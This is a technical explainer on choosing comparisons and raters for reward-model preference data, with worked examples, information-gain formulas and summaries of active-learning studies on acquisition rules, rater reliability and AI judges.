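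A single head can also provide an uncertainty estimate if the reward is a weighted sum of the features in the language model's embedding. For a response with features z, the estimate is

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses in each labelled comparison, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite where there are no data. Suppose that 100 comparisons differ by 1 in one feature only, and 4 comparisons differ by 1 in another feature only. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 for one unit of the first feature and 0.45 for one unit of the second. This measures feature coverage, but only for features that the embedding contains. If the embedding doesn't encode whether a citation is real, disagreement between heads won't reveal that gap.

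### Four rules that choose four different pairs

Suppose three reward models have scored four answers to the question of why sunsets are red. A and B are sound explanations. C explains the physics as a dialogue between two sunbeams, a format that rarely appears in the labelled data. D discusses sunscreen and doesn't answer the question.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Spread |
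|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.2 |

**Near-tie.** This rule picks the pair with the smallest gap in mean reward:

$$\min_{y,y'}\;\big|m(y)-m(y')\big|$$

It chooses A and B, whose means differ by 0.3. It doesn't use the spread, so a single reward model would be enough.

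**Greatest ensemble variance.** Each member predicts the chance that a rater will prefer one response to the other. This rule picks the pair on which those predictions vary most:

$$\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\sigma\big(r_k(y)-r_k(y')\big)\big]$$

It chooses B and C, because the members give B a 21%, 69% and 93% chance of winning.

**Thompson sampling.** This method picks a member at random and acts as if that member's rewards were correct. Double Thompson sampling does this twice and compares the two favourites:

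$$y=\arg\max r_k,\qquad y'=\arg\max r_l,\qquad k,l\text{ drawn at random}$$

Member 1 scores C highest and the others score A highest, so drawing member 1 and any other member gives the pair A and C. If both drawn members score A highest, the collector can draw again.

**Greatest optimistic quality gap.** Melikidze and colleagues introduce this rule under the name DeltaUCB. It looks for a pair in which one response could plausibly be much better than the other:

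$$\max_{y,y'}\;\big[m(y)+c\,s(y)\big]-\big[m(y')-c\,s(y')\big]$$

With c = 1, C's reward could be as high as 3.0 and D's as low as −2.2. This gap of 5.2 is the largest for any pair, so the rule selects C and D.

The amount of information that a label is expected to provide gives one way to compare these choices. If p_k is member k's prediction, and h(p) is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability p, the expected gain is

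$$h\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the rater's answer. The second is the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

| Rule | Pair | Chance that the first answer wins, by member | Total uncertainty | Expected gain |
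|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | A, B | 57%, 57%, 57% | 0.98 bits | 0 bits |
| Greatest variance | B, C | 21%, 69%, 93% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A, C | 27%, 75%, 95% | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Greatest optimistic gap | C, D | 99%, 96%, 69% | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The near-tie has the most uncertain outcome, but all three members already agree on how often raters will choose A, so the label can't help decide which member is right.

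Collectors can also choose pairs directly by expected gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this for simulated control tasks. After each label, the method updates an approximate distribution over a small set of network parameters, then draws as many reward models from it as needed. It learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four other ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty.

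All these calculations assume that the ensemble members disagree where the reward model lacks data and agree where it is right. If the members share a mistake, their predictions will have a small spread where a label would help most.

### Mixed gains in games and none on summaries

Christiano and colleagues applied the greatest-variance rule to pairs of video clips in 2017. The rule made performance worse in some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation to a better rule that would estimate the value of each answer. Gleave and Irving summarise the results as an improvement in about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks.

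Gleave and Irving then tested the idea on language, using the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They compared random choice with three rules for choosing pairs, which were near-ties, greatest ensemble variance, and a form of Thompson sampling that chose the pair with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen ensemble member. With each method, they revealed the labels of 4,096 pairs from a training set of 92,858. The reward models had 417 million parameters. None of the three rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice did.

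The likely explanation for near-ties is the one in the sunset example. Gleave and Irving suggest that raters often disagreed about these summaries, so the rule used labels on pairs whose outcome was nearly random. The variance rule should have avoided such pairs, so they checked whether the ensemble's disagreement identified its mistakes.

To do so, they needed the true chance that raters would prefer each summary, so they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth and used it to generate labels for new ensembles. They then compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

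The predictions were still well calibrated overall, meaning that when a model gave a summary a 70% chance of being chosen, raters chose it about 70% of the time. But calibration doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so this result doesn't show that the ensemble can detect the limits of what it has learned.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their experiment also left little room for improvement, because their 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with raters only 61.8% of the time even when trained on the full dataset. The pairs came from a single, fairly narrow task, and the rules could choose only from existing pairs. The result is therefore strong evidence against trusting a small ensemble's disagreement, but weaker evidence against active learning in general.

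A developer can look for comparisons similar to those the reward model has already got wrong, which avoids relying on its predicted uncertainty. Skywork AI did this for Skywork-Reward-V2. The developer first needs some trusted labels to identify those errors.

### Better estimates from a better starting model

Later work reports more success with language models. *RewardUQ* credits *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) and *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo and colleagues, 2024) with helping reward models learn more from each label. Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted double Thompson sampling to reward model training. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead chose comparisons by how much information they expected each one to provide.

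Dwaracherla, Melo and their colleagues trained several heads on the output of one pretrained network. Heads that share a fixed network have even more in common than separately trained copies of it, so Gleave and Irving's explanation looks incomplete. Other differences may matter more, such as the quality of the features the heads receive.

*RewardUQ* supports that possibility. It compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of small adapters spread through the network, random removal of features and the single-head estimate. The experiments started from Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and also from Qwen 3 models that Skywork AI had already trained as reward models.

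Their main score rewards predictions that are correct and confident, and penalises those that are confident but wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' ranges of plausible rewards don't overlap. In the sunset example with c = 1, the preference for A over B is confident because A's range of 1.9 to 2.1 lies above B's range of 1.6 to 1.8. The preference for A over C isn't confident, because C's range of −1.0 to 3.0 includes all of A's.

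Model size and the starting model affected the results most, and no method was always best. The single-head estimate did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of three training datasets. Both methods keep the language model fixed, and both improved considerably when that model had already been trained to judge responses. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

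A collector should therefore start from a good existing reward model before spending time on a more elaborate ensemble. However, *RewardUQ* measured only the quality of the uncertainty estimates and didn't use them to choose comparisons, so it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the labels. The advice also has a drawback, because Malik and colleagues found that the most accurate reward models on a benchmark were not the best for training a policy built from a different model.

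### Large quality gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues made the broadest comparison of acquisition rules. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models from 12 families generated responses, and each rule selected one pair. An AI judge scored both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and labeled the one with the higher average as preferred. The team trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on each rule's pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained policies on the same data with DPO.

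The next table shows improvements over the starting model. "Greatest uncertainty" means the widest range of plausible probabilities that one response beats the other.

| How the method chose the pair | Responses to annotate per prompt | Reward model's gain | Policy's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
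| One member's favourite and another's least favourite | 2 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Greatest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By this standard, choosing the most uncertain pair produced reward models no better than random choice did, while DeltaUCB produced clearly better ones. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. It was good at finding strong responses, but it often compared two of them, which left few poor responses in the reward model's training data.

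The pairs from two fixed models needed no annotation, because the method assumed that the larger model's response was better. These pairs produced the best policies but by far the worst reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the pairs' lack of variety. A reward model trained on such pairs could probably predict every label from the larger model's style, which would help little with responses from other models.

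The saving in labels was also much smaller for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen for large gaps outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones, so the paper's headline saving is accurate for policies. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. Random pairs were a stronger baseline for reward models, which suggests that variety matters more for training a reward model than for training a policy with DPO.

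Cutting the number of labels by a third could still be valuable. If each label takes five minutes, 20,000 fewer labels would save almost 1,700 hours of raters' time. But the developer has to generate 1.8 million responses, most of which no rater will see. This is worthwhile when the raters are specialists, but less so when an AI system provides the labels.

The team repeated the experiment with prompts from Skywork's preference dataset. The dataset's original pairs, which Skywork had curated for training reward models, produced better reward models than the pairs chosen by any of the active rules.

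### Why random selection is hard to beat

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also tested a rule that seeks large gaps, but they found no consistent benefit. Their rule worked in two stages. It first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, measured by the average negative log-probability of M sampled responses:

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

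From these prompts, it kept the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies from the policy's own probabilities. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Reward models and language models, including several versions of GPT-5, supplied the labels.

The rule did not consistently produce policies with higher win rates than random pairs did. Each cycle of choosing, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. The slowdown would probably matter less if people supplied the labels, because their work would take up much more of each cycle.

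This result may differ from Melikidze and colleagues' largely because the two studies had different responses to choose from. Oh and colleagues drew each pair from the current policy, whose responses to a prompt are often similar, so there was often no pair with a large quality gap to select. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a large model's answer with a very small model's.

The rule also had no ensemble, and its first stage doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A policy asked for a poem about a goldfish may give every individual poem a low probability because many different poems would be good. The prompt then ranks highly even if the reward model could judge all the poems perfectly.

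Active selection did help when Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness. Random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left the scores almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the loss. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training steadier in fragile cases like this one, without making it more efficient.

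They acknowledge that they tested only one rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They also trained no separate reward model on the selected pairs, so the study is a warning about policy training but gives little evidence about reward models. Its most useful lesson for a collector is that any comparison of selection methods must include random selection.

### Near-ties or large gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical argument for labeling near-ties. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool. Once a pair's plausible reward gaps all have the same sign, the preferred response is clear, and further labels can't improve the reward model's prediction for that pair.

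Their practical rule therefore starts with the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, D, and subtracts the size of the estimated gap:

$$\max_{y,y'}\;\Big[D(y,y')-\big|m(y)-m(y')\big|\Big]$$

In the sunset example, the ensemble's spread for each gap can serve as the term D. The pair C and D has the most uncertain gap, with a spread of 2.11, but all three members score C higher. The estimated gap is 3.0, so the pair scores 2.11 − 3.0 = −0.89. The rule chooses B and C, which score 1.95 − 0.7 = 1.25. A and B are the closest pair, but they score −0.3 because the members agree on the gap. The rule therefore favors pairs whose estimated gap is small but still uncertain.

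Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in a simple case. Suppose there are d pairs with nothing in common, and the true gap is 1 for all except one, where it is ε. A rule that always chooses the pair with the widest interval keeps collecting labels on every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labeling each easy pair once its answer is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

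They tested the rule on Anthropic's stored human comparisons, training a linear head on a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, heads trained on the rule's choices predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on random choices or on the choices of four other methods. Heads trained only on near-ties improved slowly at first but caught up later. The rule's heads were also better at picking the best of eight new responses, as scored by two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals for these gains included zero.

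Choosing only near-ties did badly on artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all differed along the same direction in the feature space, so the rule kept selecting pairs that differed in that direction, and their labels gave little information about the others. Someone collecting real preference data could make the same mistake by buying thousands of labels on two almost identical styles of apology.

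A simple calculation shows why both near-ties and large gaps can be poor choices. Suppose the reward is one feature multiplied by an unknown weight w, and two responses differ by δ in that feature. Their reward gap is wδ, and under the Bradley–Terry model a label provides this much statistical information about w:

$$\delta^2\,\sigma(w\delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(w\delta)\big)$$

The factor containing σ is the variance of the rater's answer and is largest at a tie, but δ² is 0 when the responses have the same amount of the feature. The product is largest when the reward gap is about 2.4, where raters choose the better response 92% of the time. A gap of 0.3 provides 5% as much information, and a gap of 5 provides 38%.

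A tie can be much more useful when there are several features. If one answer is more accurate, the other is clearer, and raters are evenly split, their labels show how they weigh accuracy against clarity. Raters may also split evenly on two paraphrases of the same answer, but those labels add almost no information for the reward model. A collector who wants near-ties should therefore choose responses with different strengths.

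The two studies with positive results also tested on different kinds of data. Zhao and Jun had to choose from existing pairs and tested on more of the same kind, so near-ties mattered. Melikidze and colleagues chose among models of very different quality and tested on a benchmark designed to have better and worse answers. Raters are also less likely to mislabel pairs with a large gap in quality, whereas the usefulness of a near-tie depends on how well the rater can judge it.

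This suggests using large optimistic gaps first, while the reward model still fails to recognise poor responses, and then moving to near-ties on which the ensemble disagrees. This order fits the earlier finding that later rounds need closer pairs. It is reasonable to try, but none of these studies tested it.

### Stored labels, AI judges and a fair test

The source of the labels limits how far these results apply to a new human dataset.

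| Study | Who labelled the pairs | What the study trained | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, or a program that knew the true score | Reward models for robots and games | Better in most tasks, worse in some |
| Gleave and Irving | People, for an earlier project | 417-million-parameter reward models | No significant gain |
| Zhao and Jun | People, for an earlier project | Linear heads on a fixed language model | Better accuracy |
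| Melikidze and colleagues | An AI judge | 8-billion-parameter reward models and policies | Better with large gaps |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges and reward models | Policies with up to 7 billion parameters | No consistent gain |

None of the language-model experiments in the table asked people to label pairs after a rule had chosen them. Gleave and Irving point out that stored data may understate the benefit of active learning, because a rule can't create pairs more informative than those already in the pool. Stored labels could also overstate the benefit, because the original raters saw a mixture of easy and hard pairs, while raters in an active project might see mostly hard ones and make more mistakes. An AI judge doesn't get tired, so experiments that use one can't detect this problem.

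A collector can test a rule during an ordinary project by choosing, for example, half of an early batch at random and half by the rule. Both halves should use the same prompts, candidate responses and raters. The developer then trains one reward model on each half and tests both on a separate set of randomly chosen comparisons. Pairs selected by the rule would give misleading scores, because they are deliberately unusual. If the rule does no better than random choice, the collector can drop it before paying for the remaining batches.

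## Sending uncertain comparisons to raters who can judge them

An acquisition rule selects comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain, regardless of whether the available raters can judge them. If the raters also find those comparisons difficult, the rule spends the budget on the labels most likely to be wrong.

### When the model and the raters are both unsure

Some causes of uncertainty affect both the reward model and the raters. When two responses are close in quality, the model predicts a small gap and raters make more mistakes. The data may also cover specialist subjects poorly because few earlier raters understood them. In other cases, only the model is uncertain. For example, anyone who knows why sunsets are red could judge the dialogue between two sunbeams.

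The value of a label depends on both the model's uncertainty and the rater's accuracy. Suppose the model gives response A a probability m of being the better one, and the rater picks the better response with probability a. The label then provides this many bits of information about which response is better:

$$h\big(ma+(1-m)(1-a)\big)-h(a)$$

As before, h(p) is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability p. The first term is the uncertainty about what the rater will answer, and the second is the part of it due to the rater's errors.

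| Model's prediction | Rater is right 55% of the time | Rater is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.007 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 80:20 | 0.005 bits | 0.26 bits |

If raters are right 55% of the time on the uncertain comparison and 85% of the time on the easier one, the easier one provides about 36 times as much information. The uncertain comparison is the better choice only if its raters are right at least 79% of the time.

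An expert may reach that accuracy but cost much more. Suppose an expert who is right 85% of the time on the uncertain comparison costs 20 times as much as a non-expert who is equally accurate on the easy one. The easy comparisons at first provide about 13 times as much information for the same money. Once the model's confidence on them reaches 99%, a label on one provides only 0.017 bits, and the expert becomes slightly better value. This is a reason to save experts for later rounds, although information about a medical answer may matter more than the same amount of information about a poem.

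### When raters are wrong more often than right

The formula gives 0.029 bits both for a rater who is right 60% of the time and for one who is right 40% of the time. That is correct if the developer knows the second rater's accuracy and can reverse their answers, but badly misleading otherwise.

Let p be the rater's true accuracy and q the accuracy that the model assumes. Starting from 50:50, one label changes the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the better response by an average of

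$$1+p\log_2 q+(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

| Assumed accuracy | True accuracy | Average change, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +0.03 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.09 |
| 85% | 85% | +0.39 |
| 85% | 55% | −0.36 |
| 85% | 40% | −0.74 |

A negative change means the model is worse with the label than without it. Trusting a rater too much does harm even if the rater is right slightly more often than wrong. If the assumed accuracy is 85%, the true accuracy must be at least 69% for the label to help.

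As in a majority vote, more labels make the problem worse. Suppose the model assumes raters are 60% accurate, the true figure is 40%, and 25 such raters label the same comparison. On average, 15 of them choose the worse response, which leaves the model 88% confident that this response is better. An ensemble trained on these labels would also agree on the wrong answer, so its epistemic uncertainty would fall and the acquisition rule would select other comparisons.

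A professional title doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises research which found that expert intuition was reliable when a subject had regular patterns and the expert had long practice with feedback. It tended to fail without these conditions, as in long-range political prediction.

### Methods that choose the rater

Most reward models are trained as if one person had given all the labels. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that three well-known RLHF projects did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

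The usual way to represent differences between raters is to add a reliability b to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(b\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

A rater with b = 0 guesses at random. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with b = 0.2 chooses A 55% of the time, and one with b = 1.73 chooses A 85% of the time. The four methods below use this model. They assume that raters share an underlying reward and that no rater is systematically wrong, so they don't address the most damaging case in the last table.

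Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let each rater's reliability vary from one comparison to another. They trained simulated robots using four simulated raters, each reliable on a different range of behaviour, and chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement. When they sent each comparison to the rater most reliable on it instead of a random one, the average final reward rose from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task. The pole-balancing gain is less certain because the five runs varied so much.

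Some comparisons suited no rater because the two clips fell within different raters' fields. A similar problem could arise if a user asks about an injury at work and one response covers compensation law while the other covers treatment. Pairing similar clips avoids this, but such pairs may be uninformative, and the balancing score fell to 580. Choosing pairs by both similarity and ensemble disagreement gave scores of 794 on balancing and 939 on walking.

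These experiments gave the algorithm each rater's exact reliability on every comparison, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is not feasible with real people. The experiments also had no version that chose comparisons at random, so the results show the value of choosing the right rater but not whether choosing comparisons by uncertainty helped.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. Their method draws a comparison at random, calculates which rater's answer should most improve the estimated reward, and asks that rater. It assumes that each rater's reliability is known and constant. In a simulation with 21 raters comparing restaurants, the method learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable rater.

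The reason is that mistakes reveal the size of a reward gap. If the gap is Δ, a label provides this much statistical information about it:

$$b^2\,\sigma(b\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(b\Delta)\big)$$

With a gap of 1, a rater with b = 10 almost always picks the better response, so their choice doesn't show how much better it is. A rater with b = 1 picks it 73% of the time and provides about 43 times as much information about the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the rater with b = 10 provides about 42 times as much information as the rater with b = 1. The method therefore tends to ask reliable raters first to learn which response is better, then less reliable raters to learn how much better it is.

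This advantage exists only if raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions may choose a dangerous answer over a safe one however large the gap is, and how often they make such mistakes is weak evidence of the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases. Best-of-n also needs only the order of the responses, so a collector who wants to improve it has little reason to seek out less reliable raters.

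Freedman and colleagues also account for the cost of asking raters. At each step, their system either acts on its current estimate of the reward or pays a particular rater to compare a random pair. A planning algorithm chooses between these options by simulating possible futures. In one test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could consult three simulated professors with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more reward when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. Random selection was easy to beat, because two of the three professors were guessing or very nearly so.

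The method can also estimate reliability. Every rater repeatedly judges the same pair, whose better item is already known. If one rater chooses that item 73% of the time and another 88% of the time, the second is about twice as reliable. In simulations with true reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Real people would remember a repeated question, so a collector would need many different comparisons with known answers and similar gaps between the two items.

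Freedman and colleagues warn that raters' estimated reliability could correlate with education or cultural background, so the method might rarely ask some groups. As with users who have unusual tastes, it could mistake a different preference for error and would then collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both at once. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and give each rater a separate reliability for each topic. Their method uses D-optimal design, which chooses observations to shrink the region of plausible weights as much as possible. At each step, this amounts to choosing the comparison and rater with the highest value of

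$$b^2\,\sigma(b\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(b\Delta)\big)\;\times\;z^\top H^{-1}z$$

Here Δ is the estimated reward gap, z is the difference between the two responses' features, and H is the total information from earlier labels. The first factor is the measure of a rater's informativeness used above, and the second works like the single-head uncertainty estimate.

Suppose a legal comparison and a cookery comparison are both near-ties, with second factors of 4 and 0.5. If the best available rater has a reliability of 0.2 on law and 1 on cookery, the legal comparison scores 0.04 and the cookery comparison 0.125. The method chooses the cookery comparison although the legal one is more uncertain. A lawyer with a reliability of 1.5 would raise the legal comparison's score to 2.25, and the method would then choose it.

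Liu and colleagues tested the choice of comparisons and the choice of raters, separately and together. The simulation used 20 raters and 1,000 labels. A second experiment used people's scores from the PRISM dataset, with 14 groups of raters, 22 topics and a budget of 5,000 labels. The trained reward model then picked the best of two to four responses to each prompt, and the table shows the average score people had given its picks.

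| Comparisons | Raters | Error in the simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Chosen | Random | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Random | Chosen | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Chosen | Chosen | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

In the simulation, the gains from choosing raters and choosing comparisons overlapped. Choosing raters reduced the error by 34% when the comparisons were random, but by only 16% when the method also chose the comparisons. On PRISM, by contrast, choosing comparisons lowered the score when raters were random and raised it when the method also chose the raters. We would expect this if the method selects comparisons that many raters judge badly.

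However, the PRISM evidence is weak. Batch size shouldn't affect purely random choice, yet the score for random choice differs by 0.6 points between the two batch sizes, so differences of that size may be noise. PRISM's scores come from real people, but Liu and colleagues model each answer as a draw from the reliability formula, and they did not use the method to send comparisons to people for labelling.

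The method also needs estimates of rater reliability before it can choose raters. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues estimated the reliabilities from preference data and then held them fixed. They set every group's reliability on the first topic to 1, which assumes that all groups judge that topic equally well. A collector starting a new project would first have to buy labels to make this estimate. In a simulation, the method remained stable when the reliabilities used for selection were too high, but the simulation didn't include raters who were wrong more often than right.

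### Routing comparisons to people or AI judges

An AI system may be the most suitable rater for a comparison. Miranda and colleagues (2024) call mixing human and AI feedback in this way "hybrid preferences". The collector then has to decide which comparisons still need a person.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's agreement with itself to decide which comparisons to send to an oracle, a trusted source of labels. The model answers each problem several times, and the method labels a response with the most common final answer as better than one with the least common. It usually accepts this label if agreement is high, and sends the problems with the lowest agreement to the oracle. It also sends some high-agreement problems that look least like those the model has solved correctly, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

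After four rounds, average accuracy across two base models had risen by 13.25 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 8.19 points on the harder MATH benchmark. With one base model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best of four other selection methods and 34.6% for random selection. On MATH, the same model reached 8.5% after the first round with CoAct and 11.0% to 11.4% with the other methods. CoAct also generates new problems for training, so routing alone may not explain the gains.

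A theorem in the paper estimates how much the AI labels help. Suppose there are N_o correct oracle labels and N_ai AI labels, of which a fraction ε are wrong at random. Using only the oracle labels leaves a policy further from the best one than using both, by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 1,000 oracle labels and 10,000 AI labels, the factor is 2.1 if 20% of the AI labels are wrong and 1.05 if 45% are wrong. The theorem requires ε to be below one half and assumes random errors, so it doesn't cover an AI judge that consistently prefers confident mistakes. These are reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, and the method uses DPO to train a policy rather than training a reward model. Its measure of agreement would be hard to apply to poems or advice, which have no single final answer to count.

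Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a reward model to score pairs of responses during policy training and send the pairs with high epistemic uncertainty to a slower AI judge that reasons before answering. The reward model estimates this uncertainty from how far a pair lies from its training data. They don't use aleatoric uncertainty to choose pairs for the judge, because a better judge may not help when people's preferences are evenly split.

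On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response often has a misleading style, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Across RM-Bench and RewardBench, the team's own reward model was less accurate on pairs it was less certain about. Sending uncertain pairs to the LLM judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

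A label from a judge with 78.9% accuracy provides about 0.26 bits on a 50:50 comparison, far more than a label from a person who is right 55% of the time. A collector could therefore send uncertain comparisons to an AI judge first, and keep human experts for topics on which the judge fails a test with known answers. Checking whether the judge agrees with itself doesn't replace that test. Routing by uncertainty also misses comparisons that the reward model gets wrong with confidence, so people should still label some comparisons chosen at random.

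### An experiment with real experts

None of the four rater-selection studies sent comparisons to real human experts.

| Study | What the method chooses | What it assumes about reliability | Raters in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Rater and comparison, by separate rules | Known for every comparison | Four simulated raters |
| Barnett and colleagues | Rater | Known and constant | 21 simulated raters |
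| Freedman and colleagues | Rater and when to ask | Constant, and known or estimated | Simulated raters, and medical tests treated as raters |
| Liu and colleagues | Rater and comparison together | Varies by topic, and known or estimated first | 20 simulated raters, then PRISM data |

A cheap first test could use MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from crowdworkers. Researchers could train a reward model on part of the data, sort the remaining comparisons by the model's uncertainty, and check whether the two groups disagree more often as uncertainty rises. Disagreement wouldn't show which group was right, and neither would the dataset's official labels, which are a majority vote of both groups, so researchers would also need independent answers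 for a sample.

Researchers could extend the earlier proposed experiment on experts and non-experts by also varying how they select comparisons. Each group would judge both random and uncertain comparisons from the same pool of prompts and responses, producing four sets of labels. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set and test all four on randomly drawn comparisons, as in the earlier design.

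The important result is the difference between selection's effect on accuracy with experts and its effect with non-experts. Suppose selection raises accuracy from 70% to 75% with experts but lowers it from 68% to 66% with non-experts. The difference is then 7 percentage points, and a collector should use selection and experts together. If selection adds the same amount with both groups, the collector can decide on each separately. If it adds less with experts, the two gains overlap, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

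Such a difference is harder to measure than a single accuracy. With 2,000 test comparisons and accuracies near 70%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for each accuracy and about 2 points for the difference, if the errors are independent. Testing all four reward models on the same comparisons should reduce this error, but the researchers would also have to repeat the selection and training several times. They could use a fifth set, in which a routing method chose the rater for each uncertain comparison, to test whether routing could match the all-expert result for less money.

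## Checking the labels and the reward model before use

Data collectors should check the labels before they check the reward model, because a reward model trained on faulty labels can still predict other labels with the same faults.

### How often raters agree

The simplest check is to give some comparisons to two raters and count how often they choose the same response. Suppose one response really is better, and each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

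$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of individual labels. A score of 90% would be a reason to check whether test comparisons leaked into the training data, or whether the reward model learned mistakes that the raters share. If some comparisons divide raters more than others, the maximum is lower and can fall as far as the agreement rate of 73%.

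The last column of this table assumes that everyone is equally accurate and makes independent errors.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data, with one another | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied none, with one another | 77.3% | 87% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% | 84% |
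| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77% | 87% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% | 75% |

These agreement rates are a poor way to rank projects. Ouyang and colleagues found that unscreened raters agreed more often than the screened raters who had supplied the training data. Stiennon and colleagues found rates from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually hard, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

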